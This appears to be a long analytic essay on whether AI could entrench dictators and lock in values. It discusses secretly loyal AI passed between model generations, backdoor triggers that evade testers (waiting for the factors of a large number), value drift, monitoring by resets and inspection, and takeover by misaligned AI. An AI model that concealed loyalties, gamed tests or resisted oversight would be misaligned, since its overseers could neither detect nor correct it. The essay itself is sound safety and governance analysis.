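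A strike hurts a ruler only if he needs the strikers' work. If AI systems and robots could do that work as cheaply, the strikers would lose their wages and do him very little harm. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots now cost about $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could bring this below $1, though robots would need much better skills to replace people. In a podcast interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar describes labour as something valuable that nobody can take away from a person. She thinks most people may have nothing left to bargain with once AI can do all labour.

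Citizens also have leverage because governments depend on their taxes. States funded by oil tend to be less accountable to their people, which economists call the resource curse, and Forethought expects a similar effect if governments can fund themselves by taxing AI companies.

These replacements would probably happen at different times, and the automation of force seems to matter most. A ruler with robot police could compel human workers for a while, but one with automated factories and human police could still see those police hold back from stopping protests, as they did in Leipzig. Once he had automated all these roles, he could also dismiss the people who had brought him to power. Forethought thinks a successful coup leader could replace even his closest allies with AI. That would remove the threat from insiders, who brought down most of the dictators in Svolik's count.

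### Open and secret loyalty

Forethought describes two ways an AI workforce could come to serve one person. One is open loyalty, in which the system openly puts a particular leader's orders first. This can happen without a plot. In one scenario, a military under pressure from a rival power buys robots to replace its soldiers, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots would carry out an illegal order.

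An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve an institution while advancing someone else's interests. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company is the person most likely to benefit. If AI systems did most of the company's research, that person could have them pass the same hidden loyalty to each new generation without any human employee knowing, until systems with that loyalty reached the government or the armed forces.

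Forethought concedes that this would be very hard today. Researchers have trained models to deceive users about their intentions, but the deception is basic and easy to discover, and hiding it in a prominent model would take a lot of technical work that colleagues would notice. Forethought worries that automation will remove those colleagues, and that outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they audit.

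A small group might not need AI in the army at first. If its members alone had access to AI systems much more capable than everyone else's, they could use them to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons until they were strong enough to take over. Forethought treats such exclusive access as a separate danger that also makes both kinds of loyalty easier to create.

AI systems with secret loyalties threaten dictators as well as democracies. If a ruler buys an AI police force from a company and cannot check the technology, the company may be able to use that force to replace him.

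### Evidence from existing autocracies

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines records of protests and other unrest in China's city-level prefectures in the 2010s with government contracts for facial-recognition AI. Police bought more of this AI after unrest. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, was followed by a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations in AI purchases in the next quarter.

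Places with more unrest buy more AI, so comparing unrest in places with more and less AI would have been misleading. The economists instead identified weather conditions in which unrest was more likely, then tested whether such weather had a smaller effect in prefectures that had already bought more AI. One standard deviation more police AI reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. Where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, a similar increase in the combined stock reduced it by half or more, although cameras alone made no clear difference.

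AI that other government departments bought did not have this effect, which counts against the idea that well-run prefectures simply have both more technology and less unrest. However, the main estimate isn't very precise. In two of its four versions, it is significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not interpret their results as showing that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

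The study gives some early evidence of AI replacing human enforcers. A year after buying facial-recognition AI, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks. Police contracts also improved the technology. Companies that won their first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest produced about 49% more software within two years and became three times as likely to start exporting. A regime that buys AI to control its people may therefore get better AI for controlling them later.

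More recent work finds that these systems still rely heavily on people. Law considers it unclear whether AI has reduced the total cost of keeping order in China, which a Taiwanese defence institute estimated at 1,331.7 billion yuan in 2019, more than the official military budget of 1,189.9 billion. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six systems, including the IJOP policing platform in China, the Sfera facial-recognition system in Russia, and others in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Israel.

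Sania and colleagues expected the features that assist authoritarian practices to vary greatly between kinds of regime, but found them in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations. One of these features was that users of the systems often did not follow the rules for human oversight. Having a human formally in charge is therefore less reassuring than many people assume, because someone who routinely approves whatever the software recommends provides little of the protection that Jäger did. The researchers studied only six cases, which they chose partly because public documents in English existed, so their findings are not enough to establish how common this is or how much the systems reduce dissent.

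Dissent has continued in China and Iran. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* notes that Chinese people still protest over land seizures, unpaid wages, pollution and local corruption. In 2022 officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' COVID health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. That November, crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against the lockdowns. The government dropped most of the restrictions in December, but it also detained or pressured some of the protesters. In Iran, AI-driven cameras failed to make women comply with the dress code, and the government survived the larger uprising that followed by having men shoot people.

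### The claim that AI already makes rebellion nearly impossible

Some people think existing AI is enough to keep an established dictatorship in power forever. In their scenario, a government makes everyone wear a tracker that records speech and body language and sends the recordings to a language model, so nobody could safely express dissent, let alone organise. Some of them conclude that a long pause in AI development would be dangerous, because countries would fall into such dictatorships one by one and never recover. Truex had a milder version of this worry, that the Chinese government had "invented its way out of the problem of revolution".

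Anastasopoulos and Lian object that prediction always produces errors and that dissidents are rare. If ten people in a million are real threats and a system judges each person correctly 99% of the time, it would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one suspect in a thousand would be a real threat. Police could ignore the alerts, or pursue them and create new enemies. Anastasopoulos and Lian think AI is good at confirming a known suspect's identity but much worse at finding unknown suspects among millions of people.

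They also claim that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic, which seems too strong. A second test with independent errors and the same accuracy would reduce the 10,000 innocent suspects to about 100, and a third would reduce them to about one, with nearly all the real threats still on the list. Human investigators are too expensive to check 10,000 people this way, but AI investigators might not be. The main difficulty is making the errors independent, because someone who leaves their phone at home and speaks in code may fool all three tests.

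Punishing innocent people by mistake is a problem for a ruler only because they can hurt him by protesting, working badly, or having relatives in the police. A ruler who no longer needed human workers or police could accept far more mistakes.

The two China scholars Truex interviewed doubted that any victory would be final. Roberts describes censorship as a game of cat and mouse, in which people learn what the government watches and change their behaviour. Jennifer Pan notes that AI also produces far more material for censors to sort through, so the net effect on their costs is unknown. Compulsory trackers would be harder to evade than the surveillance and censorship people now get around with masks and coded words, but somebody would still have to arrest those who took their trackers off.

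With current technology, a ruler still relies mostly on humans to enforce his orders. Trackers could make a popular uprising very hard to organise, but insiders have removed far more dictators than uprisings have, and the people who ran the trackers would be well placed to plot against the ruler. Hadshar told Qureshi that if AI never advanced beyond its level at the end of 2025, she would expect companies and governments to gain power, but only within the historical range. Existing AI can probably make some dictatorships last longer, but there is little sign that it can end a ruler's dependence on human enforcers.

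### What happens if the AI is not loyal

An AI-empowered regime needs AI that does what the ruler wants when nobody else can correct it. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that authoritarian states will fail to build such AI and that autonomous AI will make them less secure. Autonomous AI may develop in ways its makers cannot predict, and secret police who control people through threats cannot frighten software into confessing or complying. The paper also predicts that AI will leave many citizens redundant and disaffected.

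These points help a ruler as well as harm him. His opponents cannot threaten or bribe his enforcement AI either, at least if it has no goals of its own to bargain over, and citizens whose work is no longer needed have lost the power to strike. The argument therefore depends on whether rulers can align AI with their own aims.

In 2025 Forethought judged that it was still difficult to make AI systems keep to their rules when someone deliberately tries to get round them. A ruler's opponents would have every reason to try, and if they could persuade police robots not to make arrests, the robots would be a poor replacement for conscripts who obey out of fear. Forethought also thinks that a military may rush poorly tested systems into service if it believes its country's survival is at stake. A ruler who feared a coup could do the same, believing it more dangerous to wait.

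Thousands of robots running copies of one model would share its flaws, whereas human soldiers desert one at a time and for different reasons. Forethought raises a similar concern about hacking: if one AI project designed most of a country's military systems, those systems might reuse the same software, and a few vulnerabilities could be enough to compromise most of them. A hidden misalignment could spread in the same way.

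Forethought accepts that AI-enabled coups could happen whether or not anyone solves alignment. People are unlikely to attempt a coup with obviously misaligned AI, but they might use systems that only seem loyal. Such a coup might succeed until the AI systems took power for themselves. If a human regime collapsed this way, misaligned AI would rule. People who prefer a human regime often count its possible collapse in its favour, but this kind of collapse would lead to the outcome they fear more.

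### Rivals inside and outside the regime

A ruler who replaced his generals with AI would still depend on the people who could train, inspect and update it, as earlier rulers depended on their palace guards. A minister might want the systems in his own department to obey him, and the head of the AI project might secretly make them loyal to himself. As long as several people had some control over the AI, each could check the others, and the ruler would still have to bargain, which would keep the regime somewhat open.

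The ruler could try to end this dependence too, by having AI do the research and auditing. Forethought expects such automation to concentrate control within AI projects until perhaps only a few senior people have access to the best systems. Rivalry among insiders would then decide who ended up in control, and the winner could rule through the same systems. This rivalry seems a good reason to expect turnover in the early years, before the ruler has secured the AI, but a poor reason to expect it to continue forever.

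Foreign competitors might outlast domestic opposition. They could shelter exiles, broadcast news, or try to hack the enforcement systems, and a regime that fell behind in AI could lose a war. Many regimes would also depend on foreign suppliers. Feldstein calls China a key source of AI technology for authoritarian governments, and Law describes leaked documents that show it exporting surveillance and censorship systems. A dictator who relied on another state's systems to police his country would be secure only as long as that state supported him.

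80,000 Hours argues that foreign competition could fail to protect people if one state had much more advanced AI than its rivals, because that state could conquer them or threaten them into complying. Forethought thinks a lead could grow quickly once AI does AI research, so a coup in the leading country might eventually give the coup's leaders effective control over the rest of the world.

### AI trained to refuse

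If soldiers' consciences have been a check on rulers, developers could try to give AI something similar. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution describing the values and conduct it trains its Claude models to have. It says Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Helping a group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of a few things Claude must never do, whatever its instructions.

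Forethought recommends that AI developers require their systems to follow the law and to refuse to insert secret loyalties into other systems. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers and arrange command so that no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup.

Such rules are hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities may disagree about what is legal, and an AI system may lack the context to judge. A leader with good AI advisers could devise a justification that persuades the system, or split a coup into steps that each look harmless. Militaries may also be unwilling to let machines overrule officers. According to Forethought, today's military AI is designed only to follow instructions, while human operators are responsible for obeying the law.

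Even an AI system that rightly refused to help a ruler might not stop him for long. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to object openly but not to deceive its overseers, sabotage their work, or resist being retrained or shut down. This is reasonable because nobody can yet confirm that a model's values are sound, and a model that resisted correction might be defending bad ones. But whoever controls the model and the computers that train it could train it to stop refusing. An autocrat who builds his own AI would not have to build in refusals.

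Refusal therefore protects people best before a takeover, while companies, courts and legislatures still have some say in how developers train AI. A model that resisted retraining would be a stronger obstacle to a tyrant, but the AI would then ultimately decide who may rule. If its makers had given it the wrong values, nobody could correct those values.

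## Keeping an institution's goals unchanged for centuries or longer

A regime that relies on AI to rule for centuries must keep that AI loyal and its own goals unchanged. Past institutions have been poor at preserving their goals, because each generation of a church, party or state interprets the aims it inherits a little differently. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would overcome this problem by making AGI-based institutions possible. In these institutions, AI systems built to pursue a fixed goal would do all the essential work.

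They argue that such an institution would have to store a detailed specification of its values without loss, build AI that pursues those values, and keep outsiders from disrupting it. They claim that a well-resourced group could do all this, not that any group will, and they allow that developing AI with the right stabilising features might take some time after AGI arrives.

### Storing values without loss

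Writing preserves people's views better than memory does, but a text records very little of what its author thought. Nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have said about a technology they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues think AGI would solve this by letting people store minds as well as texts. The stored mind could be a software emulation of a human brain, or an AI system that had spent a long time learning the founders' concepts and working through difficult cases with them. Officials facing a new problem centuries later could ask it for a ruling. The institution's goal could be almost anything, such as making all future decisions democratically, enforcing a ban on certain weapons, revering one religion, or always doing what a particular group of people would have wanted.

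A stored mind is a long string of binary digits, so an institution can protect it with digital error correction. The simplest method is to keep several copies of each digit and go by the majority. Suppose each copy independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two are, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. With five copies, at least three have to be wrong, which happens about 0.001% of the time. Each further pair of copies cuts the risk roughly thirtyfold.

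Over long periods, repair matters as much as the number of copies. If each copy has a 1% chance of failing each year and nobody repairs any, about 63% will have failed after a century, so the majority will probably be wrong. The table assumes that the institution compares the copies once a year and resets any that differ from the majority.

| Copies | Chance that the majority is wrong in a given year | Within 1,000 years | Within a million years |
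|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | nearly certain | certain |
| 3 | 0.03% | 26% | certain |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1% | nearly certain |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.03% | 29% |
| 9 | 0.000001% | 0.001% | 1% |

Real hardware is far more reliable than this. Suppose each digit in computer memory has about a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of being corrupted per day, and the institution keeps five copies and corrects them daily. The chance of a lasting error anywhere in a petabyte (a million gigabytes) over a billion years is then about 1 in 10,000. To guard against fires and earthquakes, the institution could keep the whole store at each of five sites far apart. If each site had a 0.1% chance of destruction on any day and took a day to replace, the chance of losing all five at once within a billion years would be about 0.04%.

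That scheme needs 25 copies of every digit. Finnveden, answering a reader's question, agreed that this would be a heavy burden if a civilisation did it for all its data, but thought it would be easy to manage for a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers. An institution can also protect its calculations by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common result. For a computation of *w* steps, the total work grows in proportion to *w* log *w*, which stays manageable even when *w* is huge.

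### Building AI that pursues the stored goal

Even a perfectly preserved goal has no effect unless something acts on it. Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI, but they think an institution aiming at lock-in would face an easier version of the problem than the one AI developers usually have in mind.

AI of about human ability would be enough to preserve an institution's goals, so the institution would not have to control anything much smarter than its own staff. A dominant institution could also ban competing AI, which would let it use slow and wasteful methods, such as spending years examining how one system works inside. The AI's values might not have to match the founders' perfectly. Founders might prefer to pass their values imperfectly to AI once than to rely on many generations of human successors, each of which might misunderstand the one before.

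AI could be more dependable than human staff, who nearly always have other desires, such as for status or survival. Testers could also put an AI system through thousands of simulated emergencies before trusting it with a real one. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that this version of the alignment problem is probably solvable, given enough time and investment.

Much of this depends on the institution already being dominant. A ruler who needs loyal AI to become dominant cannot spend decades testing it or stop rivals from building better systems, so he would face something close to the ordinary alignment problem.

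### Why copying does not stop persuasion

An AI system that starts out aligned might not stay aligned. Finnveden and colleagues call this danger value drift, a gradual and unintended change of goals. Error correction keeps data intact and makes programs run correctly, but it doesn't stop an AI system from changing its mind after reading a persuasive essay, because that involves no hardware fault.

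The arithmetic above assumes that copies fail independently. They would not if the copies were stored minds that decided hard cases by majority vote, and some argument could persuade any mind of their design. If all five heard it, they would all change their view and vote the same way. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that they all hear such an argument, the yearly risk of failure is at least 0.1%, however many copies there are. That is low by historical standards but far too high for permanent rule.

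How hard it is to keep an institution's goals unchanged depends on how its AI systems hold their goals. If a system kept its goal in a separate file that learning never changed, the institution would have to do little more than protect the file. Human values seem instead to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, so a person can acquire new values while learning something else. The same might be true of AI, and any AI competent enough to run a state would have to keep learning.

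### Defences against value drift

Finnveden and colleagues propose several defences that rely on restoring a mind to an earlier state, which no human institution has ever been able to do.

When the institution faced an unfamiliar case or a high-stakes decision, it could restore an unchanged early copy of its AI and ask it to judge. The copy would have had no time to drift, but it would need to learn enough about the present to understand the question, and whoever briefed it could sway it. The institution could therefore restore many copies and give each a different summary, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. The copies could advise on how to brief further copies and then compare their conclusions. If the verdict changed with the order of the arguments, it might be unreliable. Varying the briefings would make the copies' errors less alike, although they would still share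 the original's weaknesses.

Routine work needs less care because the institution could often reset its AI workers to a well-tested state. They would have little time to stray, and testers would have only short stretches of experience to check. An AI researcher that has to think about a subject for years could not be reset so often. Instead, copies of it that had spent much less time on the subject could supervise it and approve every new design. The copies might not be able to tell whether a design was the best available, but they would only need to recognise a catastrophic one.

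Finnveden and colleagues think it would help to have one central source interpret the institution's goal. Supervisors would check whether each system was trying to follow the central source's interpretation, which is easier than checking whether a complicated set of values had survived. A system that was unsure could ask the central source. Using several interpreters who settled their disagreements in advance would avoid the danger of relying on a single one.

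An AI that had secretly turned against the institution might behave well in tests and badly afterwards. The testers would be at least as capable as the AI, so they could usually notice any clue it could use to recognize a test. But they couldn't simulate everything. For example, a disloyal AI could wait to misbehave until it saw the factors of a very large number, which are easy to check but too hard for the testers to find. The institution could therefore closely supervise systems whenever they met something unprecedented, and inspect their internal workings for signs of disloyalty. The inspectors could look only at the parts that reveal a change of goals, so that they never had to read the argument that caused it.

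Resetting and testing minds in this way could be a moral catastrophe if the AI systems were conscious. Finnveden and colleagues mention this but still describe the methods, because they also want to know what an unscrupulous group could do. They think it more likely than not that an institution could almost entirely eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. These methods would work together, but most are untried on any system that had to run a state.

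### Stability by ending moral inquiry

Some arguments might get past all these defences. Well-informed copies might keep accepting an argument whose conclusion less-informed copies rejected, with no way to tell which group was right. Finnveden and colleagues observe that a sufficiently cautious institution need not settle the matter. It could choose a safe but inferior policy, build weak AI systems to recognise the troublesome argument, and keep everyone else from encountering it. It could also refuse to investigate any unnecessary philosophical question, so that even values that would prove incoherent on reflection could last indefinitely.

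In a hypothetical regime, the founders believed that some group of people barely feels pain. Centuries later, an AI system studying the brain finds that these people feel pain as much as anyone, and concludes that the regime should stop mistreating them. A restored copy of the founders' adviser hears a short summary and says the system has abandoned a principle the founders never wanted broken. This counts as drift by one of the tests that Finnveden and colleagues suggest. The institution resets the system and bars further work on the subject.

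People have often corrected their moral errors by learning something and then rejecting what they used to believe. A defence that treats disagreement with an institution's original values as a fault will treat these corrections as faults too. Barring ideas that threaten those values therefore keeps them stable by stopping moral inquiry among those who have power. Finnveden and colleagues do not recommend this, and they hope that few institutions would refuse to investigate philosophical questions. Founders could instead permit changes that come from moral reflection and use the other defences to protect that reflection from tampering, but they would then have to accept that their own views might be rejected.

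A regime whose important AI systems were reliably loyal could let its subjects think and publish whatever they liked, since their opinions could not threaten it. Finnveden and colleagues see an exception if the AI stays loyal only as long as it never hears certain arguments. The regime would then have a reason to stop people from inventing those arguments, which would require watching them closely.

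A still more extreme institution could halt technological progress as well, so that it never had to apply its values to new situations. This could work on Earth for a very long time, but a civilisation that never developed interstellar travel would not outlast the planet.

### Preventing disruption from outside

An institution with unchanging goals could still be destroyed by an asteroid or an army. Ord estimates that natural disasters pose an existential risk to humanity of about 1 in 10,000 this century. If that rate stayed constant, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving a million years. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution run by AI would be much more resilient than humanity. Large impacts and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly because their dust can block sunlight for years and kill the plants that people and animals eat. AI systems that ran on nuclear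 power or stored energy would not need the plants, and no biological pandemic could infect them. So they could survive a disaster that killed the regime's human rulers and continue to carry out the rulers' instructions.

Human opponents are a harder problem, and here Finnveden and colleagues make the strong assumption that the institution has uncontested military and economic dominance. If loyal AI did all the essential work, opponents could hurt the institution only by attacking it, and the institution could assign an AI system to watch each of them.

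In 2022, hardware that probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. Using it to watch one person around the clock would have cost nearly $88,000 a year, far too much to do for everyone. The price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to make society much richer. If the price fell a hundredfold, watching one person would cost about $880 a year. They doubt that the institution would need to watch everyone constantly, because it would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, becoming strong enough to rival it, or leaving for parts of space it did not control. They are most uncertain about hacking, since one successful attack might do worldwide damage when power is so centralised.

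An institution could also become dominant without conquest. Finnveden and colleagues consider a case in which a large majority of the world's powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. AI built to enforce a compromise between those powers could make such an agreement easier to trust.

### How confident Finnveden and colleagues are

Finnveden and colleagues think the parts of the argument about storing values and preventing disruption are solid. They are less sure about aligning AI and keeping it aligned. They know of no credible objection to the possibility of total stability, but have no argument that identifies and rules out every possible source of drift.

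They are most confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so without economic growth, new technology or new ideas. Lasting billions or trillions of years would require space travel and expose the institution to unforeseen physical events and, above all, to aliens. Setting aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They consider fairly robust only the weaker claim that this is at least plausible, by which they mean a probability of 20% or more.

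These numbers measure only whether stability is possible, not how likely anyone is to achieve it. The claim about millions of years matters most for the comparison with rule by misaligned AI, and the argument for it relies on the least demanding assumptions. The rulers also give up the most in that version, including any chance of learning that they were wrong.

### The objection that institutions rot

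The economist Robin Hanson doubts that long-lived things keep their values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), his review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal, but their values often change greatly. Software is also immortal, but it changes and decays. He also sees good reasons to doubt that AI will hold its values in a separate module.

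In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson asks whether a world government, with no rival to replace it, would decay as software and other systems do. Programmers keep adding features and adapting old software to new machines until its parts depend on one another so heavily that every change becomes difficult, and someone eventually replaces the whole system. Legal codes tangle in a similar way, though rulers can sometimes simplify them, as Justinian did with Roman law. Older firms grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall.

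Human institutions change partly because new people keep joining them, and an institution that could restore its original staff would not have that problem. The comparison with software gives Hanson limited support, because an untouched program on a working machine gives the same results as before, and most of the decay comes from efforts to keep up with a changing world. A regime could avoid most of this decay by stopping the world from changing. Avoiding it would be harder if the regime wanted to keep growing, because its AI systems would have to learn and its rules would have to cover cases their makers never foresaw.

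Some forms of decay would not end a regime. Hanson cites evidence that a firm's chance of dying doesn't seem to depend on its age, even though its growth slows as it gets older. A world government could become clumsy and stagnant but stay in power, because it would have no rivals to take advantage. However, Hanson also cites a 2023 study of premodern states that found they became more vulnerable with age, which counts against assuming that a declining regime is secure.

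Hanson has since qualified his position in *Beware Competent World Govt*, admitting that he had missed the most worrying scenario, a competent world government with bad values. He reached this scenario by imagining a government that adopted futarchy, his proposal to choose policies with betting markets, and tied it to measures of long-term success. If better methods of governing can prevent decay, we cannot count on decay to end a bad regime.

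Hanson also objects that MacAskill's account needs a single power to take over the world suddenly through a very rapid jump in AI ability, which he considers unlikely. Finnveden and colleagues' argument does not need such a jump, because the major powers could create the institution by agreement, or one power could gradually become secure, as in MacAskill's lock-in escape velocity. Hanson adds that even a power that ruled all of Earth's civilisation would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so "forever" is not really the issue. That is true, but it offers little comfort to someone choosing between two regimes that would each last a billion years.

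### Competition between societies

Holden Karnofsky has argued in a series of essays that this may be the most important century in history, but he considers lock-in a weak point of his case. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his original discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that its main support was a set of informal notes by Riedel. The essay by Finnveden and colleagues, published afterwards, fills much of that gap.

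Like Finnveden and colleagues, Karnofsky thinks technology could remove most of the things that change societies. For example, he imagines people who live as software in a virtual environment that resets itself whenever some key feature changes. He considers military competition between societies the source of change most likely to last, because an unchanging society can still lose a war to a changing one.

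He gives three reasons why even this might end. Whoever first automated science could get centuries' worth of progress ahead of everyone else within months, great powers could agree to divide up the galaxy, or settlements in space might prove much easier to defend than to attack. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* similarly argues that a world government, strong coordination between states, or a strong advantage for defenders could each in principle stop competitive pressure. Assadi finds it hard to see how, without at least one of these, people could avoid a future that almost no one would have chosen.

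Competition might therefore keep any single regime from becoming permanent, but it would not necessarily leave the long-run outcome open. Karnofsky thinks competition could favour beings that do little except work, fight and gather resources, wherever they started. The outcome would then be fairly predictable even though no one had locked it in. A person who prefers a human regime because rivals could one day replace it should ask what kind of rival would win.

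### Concepts that change their meaning

A goal has to be stated in terms of other concepts, and those concepts can shift. Suppose a regime's AI must protect "the citizens", and people can later make software copies of themselves. The stored data is unchanged, but the AI now has to decide whether each copy is a citizen. Finnveden and colleagues consider this kind of drift especially hard to handle.

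The institution could get an answer by restoring an early copy of the AI and asking it to decide, but the copy might have no view about software people until someone explained them, and its view might depend on the explanation. A central interpreter could then make a ruling that every part of the institution followed. This would keep the parts from splitting into factions with different ideas of who counts, but it would not show that the ruling matched what the founders meant, and in some cases they may have meant nothing definite.

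The objection therefore weakens the claim that an institution could stay faithful to its founders more than the claim that it could be stable. A regime could interpret its goal slightly arbitrarily each time the world changed and remain as oppressive as before. Enough of these interpretations might still leave it with a goal far from the founders' original one. An institution that wanted to avoid this would have a further reason to prevent new situations from arising.

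Enough reflection might also lead institutions with very different starting values to behave alike. Finnveden and colleagues allow that this moral convergence might occur if there are moral truths to discover. Their claim that many different sets of values could last would then hold only for institutions that refused to ask certain philosophical questions.

### Whether misaligned AI could use the same methods

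Error correction and distant backups protect a goal regardless of who chose it. But Finnveden and colleagues decline to discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover. Their case for extreme stability concerns institutions whose founders have solved alignment, as the founders of a successful AI-empowered human regime would have. It does not by itself support the premise that misaligned AI in power would never change.

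A misaligned AI would have one clear advantage in keeping its goals unchanged, because its values already exist in digital form and it could copy itself exactly. A human ruler would first have to get his values into an AI system, unless he could copy his own mind. That transfer could introduce errors that he might never discover.

A misaligned AI can rely on exact copies of itself to preserve its goals only as long as it needs no new abilities. If it wanted a more capable successor, it would have to make that successor pursue the original AI's goals, which is the same alignment problem its human makers failed to solve. A human regime that ran on loyal AI would have at least some of the tools for aligning the next generation of AI.

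After taking power, a misaligned AI might develop tools for keeping its goals unchanged, since it could run many copies of itself on the problem and refuse to build a successor until it was confident the successor would share those goals. It could safely wait only if no other AI threatened to overtake it. If several AIs with different goals had taken power together, each would have the same reason to hurry as a human ruler facing rivals.

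The two regimes would be about equally able to preserve their goals once they had secured their dominance and learned to align their successors. Before then, the human regime might well be more stable, contrary to what people usually assume. But instability among AI rulers would not necessarily help people, because the AI systems' goals could change many times without ever becoming goals that humans would choose.

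## Rulers who do not die

A human ruler would not need to transfer his values to an AI system if he never had to leave office. Musk contrasts a mortal dictator with an immortal AI, assuming that a human ruler must eventually leave office. But doctors might one day slow or stop a ruler's ageing, engineers might run a copy of his brain on a computer, or they might train an AI system to judge as he would. Some of these methods are much closer to existing than others, and they differ in how far the result would still be the same ruler.

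### Slower ageing

Rulers have long tried to extend their lives. 80,000 Hours cites several examples from MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Chinese emperors drank elixirs of immortality, some of which probably contained lead. Kim Il-Sung, the founder of North Korea, spent public money on longevity research and received transfusions of young people's blood. Kazakhstan's Nazarbayev spent millions on longevity, which reportedly produced only a yoghurt drink.

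On 3 September 2025, a microphone on Chinese state television's live feed caught part of a conversation between Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, both aged 72, as they walked to a military parade in Beijing. According to *Hot mic picks up Putin and Xi discussing organ transplants and immortality* (2025), a Reuters report published by RNZ, Putin's interpreter said in Chinese that biotechnology was developing. After an inaudible passage, the interpreter said that doctors could keep transplanting organs, so that people might grow younger as they lived longer and "even achieve immortality". Xi replied that some predicted humans might live to 150 this century.

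Putin later confirmed that they had discussed the subject. At a press conference, he talked about life expectancy and said population ageing would have social, political and economic consequences, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin and Xi Caught on Hot Mic Discussing Longevity and Immortality* (2025).

The exchange shows that both men have at least a passing interest in living much longer, but not that either plans to rule for another eighty years. Xi was repeating other people's forecast, and Putin's remarks in the recording are in an interpreter's words because his own Russian is not clearly audible.

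Russia's spending is better evidence of serious interest. A 2026 Wall Street Journal article, which the Greek newspaper To Vima carried, describes a $26 billion state programme that Putin unveiled in 2024. Its scientists say they have printed human cartilage and a mouse's thyroid gland, and they aim to replace human organs by 2030. They have published little in major international journals. Alexander Ostrovskiy, a pioneer of the technique who has left Russia, suspects the scientists are telling Putin what he wants to hear. The article also mentions a Soviet physician whom Stalin praised for claiming that people could live to 150, and who died at 65.

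Organ transplants are unlikely to give a ruler a very long life. Deseret News' *Can organ transplants help someone live to 150?* (2025) reports that the head of the American Society of Transplant Surgeons' council said there was no scientific evidence that they could. Surgeons also cannot transplant a brain, according to Pattillo's *Could organ transplants really help you live to 150?* (2025), and a ruler whose mind was failing would not stay in control for long, even with a new heart.

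Other research on ageing is more serious but still early. The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025) describes a prize of up to $81 million for developing, by 2030, a treatment that makes patients' muscles, brains and immune systems twenty years younger. The geneticist David Sinclair, whose laboratory reports reversing the effective age of cells in animals, said the prize had moved the field towards human trials. Many of the clinicians the magazine interviewed doubted that anyone would meet the target. Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 aged 122, still has the longest confirmed human lifespan.

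MacAskill's argument in his Forethought essay does not depend on this research succeeding soon, because he expects AGI to speed up science enormously. A ruler who stopped ageing would be the same man in the same body, so nobody would have to decide whether he was still the legitimate ruler. He could still die in an accident or be assassinated.

### Emulated rulers

Whole-brain emulation, which runs a copy of a person's brain on a computer, could keep a ruler in power rather than only preserve his judgment for later officials to consult.

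The technology is a long way off. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In 2025 others published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a wiring diagram alone does not show everything about how neurons behave or how learning changes them. The methods behind these maps also require cutting preserved brain tissue into extremely thin slices, which a ruler's body could not survive.

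Whether the emulation would be the same person as the ruler is an old question about personal identity, but his subjects would have little reason to care about the answer, since the emulation would have the same memories, grudges and aims. The question matters more to the ruler. If he thought of the emulation as somebody else, he might refuse to give it power while he lived and make it his successor instead. After his death, his generals might refuse to take orders from software, unless he had already replaced them.

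An emulated ruler would also depend on the computers that ran him. Whoever controlled them could pause him, copy him or alter his memories, which no palace guard could do to a biological ruler. He would need secure and loyal AI to guard the hardware before he could safely be emulated.

### An AI trained to judge as the ruler would

Imitation is the closest of these methods to existing technology. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and used the transcripts to build an AI stand-in for each person. The stand-ins matched people's answers to a standard social survey about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when they retook it two weeks later.

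Predicting survey answers is much easier than predicting how someone would respond to a crisis that nobody has imagined. A ruler's speeches would be a poor guide to his responses, since aides write many of them and he has reasons to hide his motives. He could instead spend years correcting the system's judgments, but after his death nobody would have the authority to say that its judgments differed from his.

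An AI that imitates a dead ruler seems more like the executor of his will than like the ruler himself. MacAskill still treats a close imitation and an emulation as equally good ways for a dictator's values to persist, and for the people being ruled, this is right if the imitation is accurate. But an AI could imitate the ruler well in every test and have different goals, in which case people would live under a misaligned AI that governed in his name.

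### The debate on longer lives and dictators

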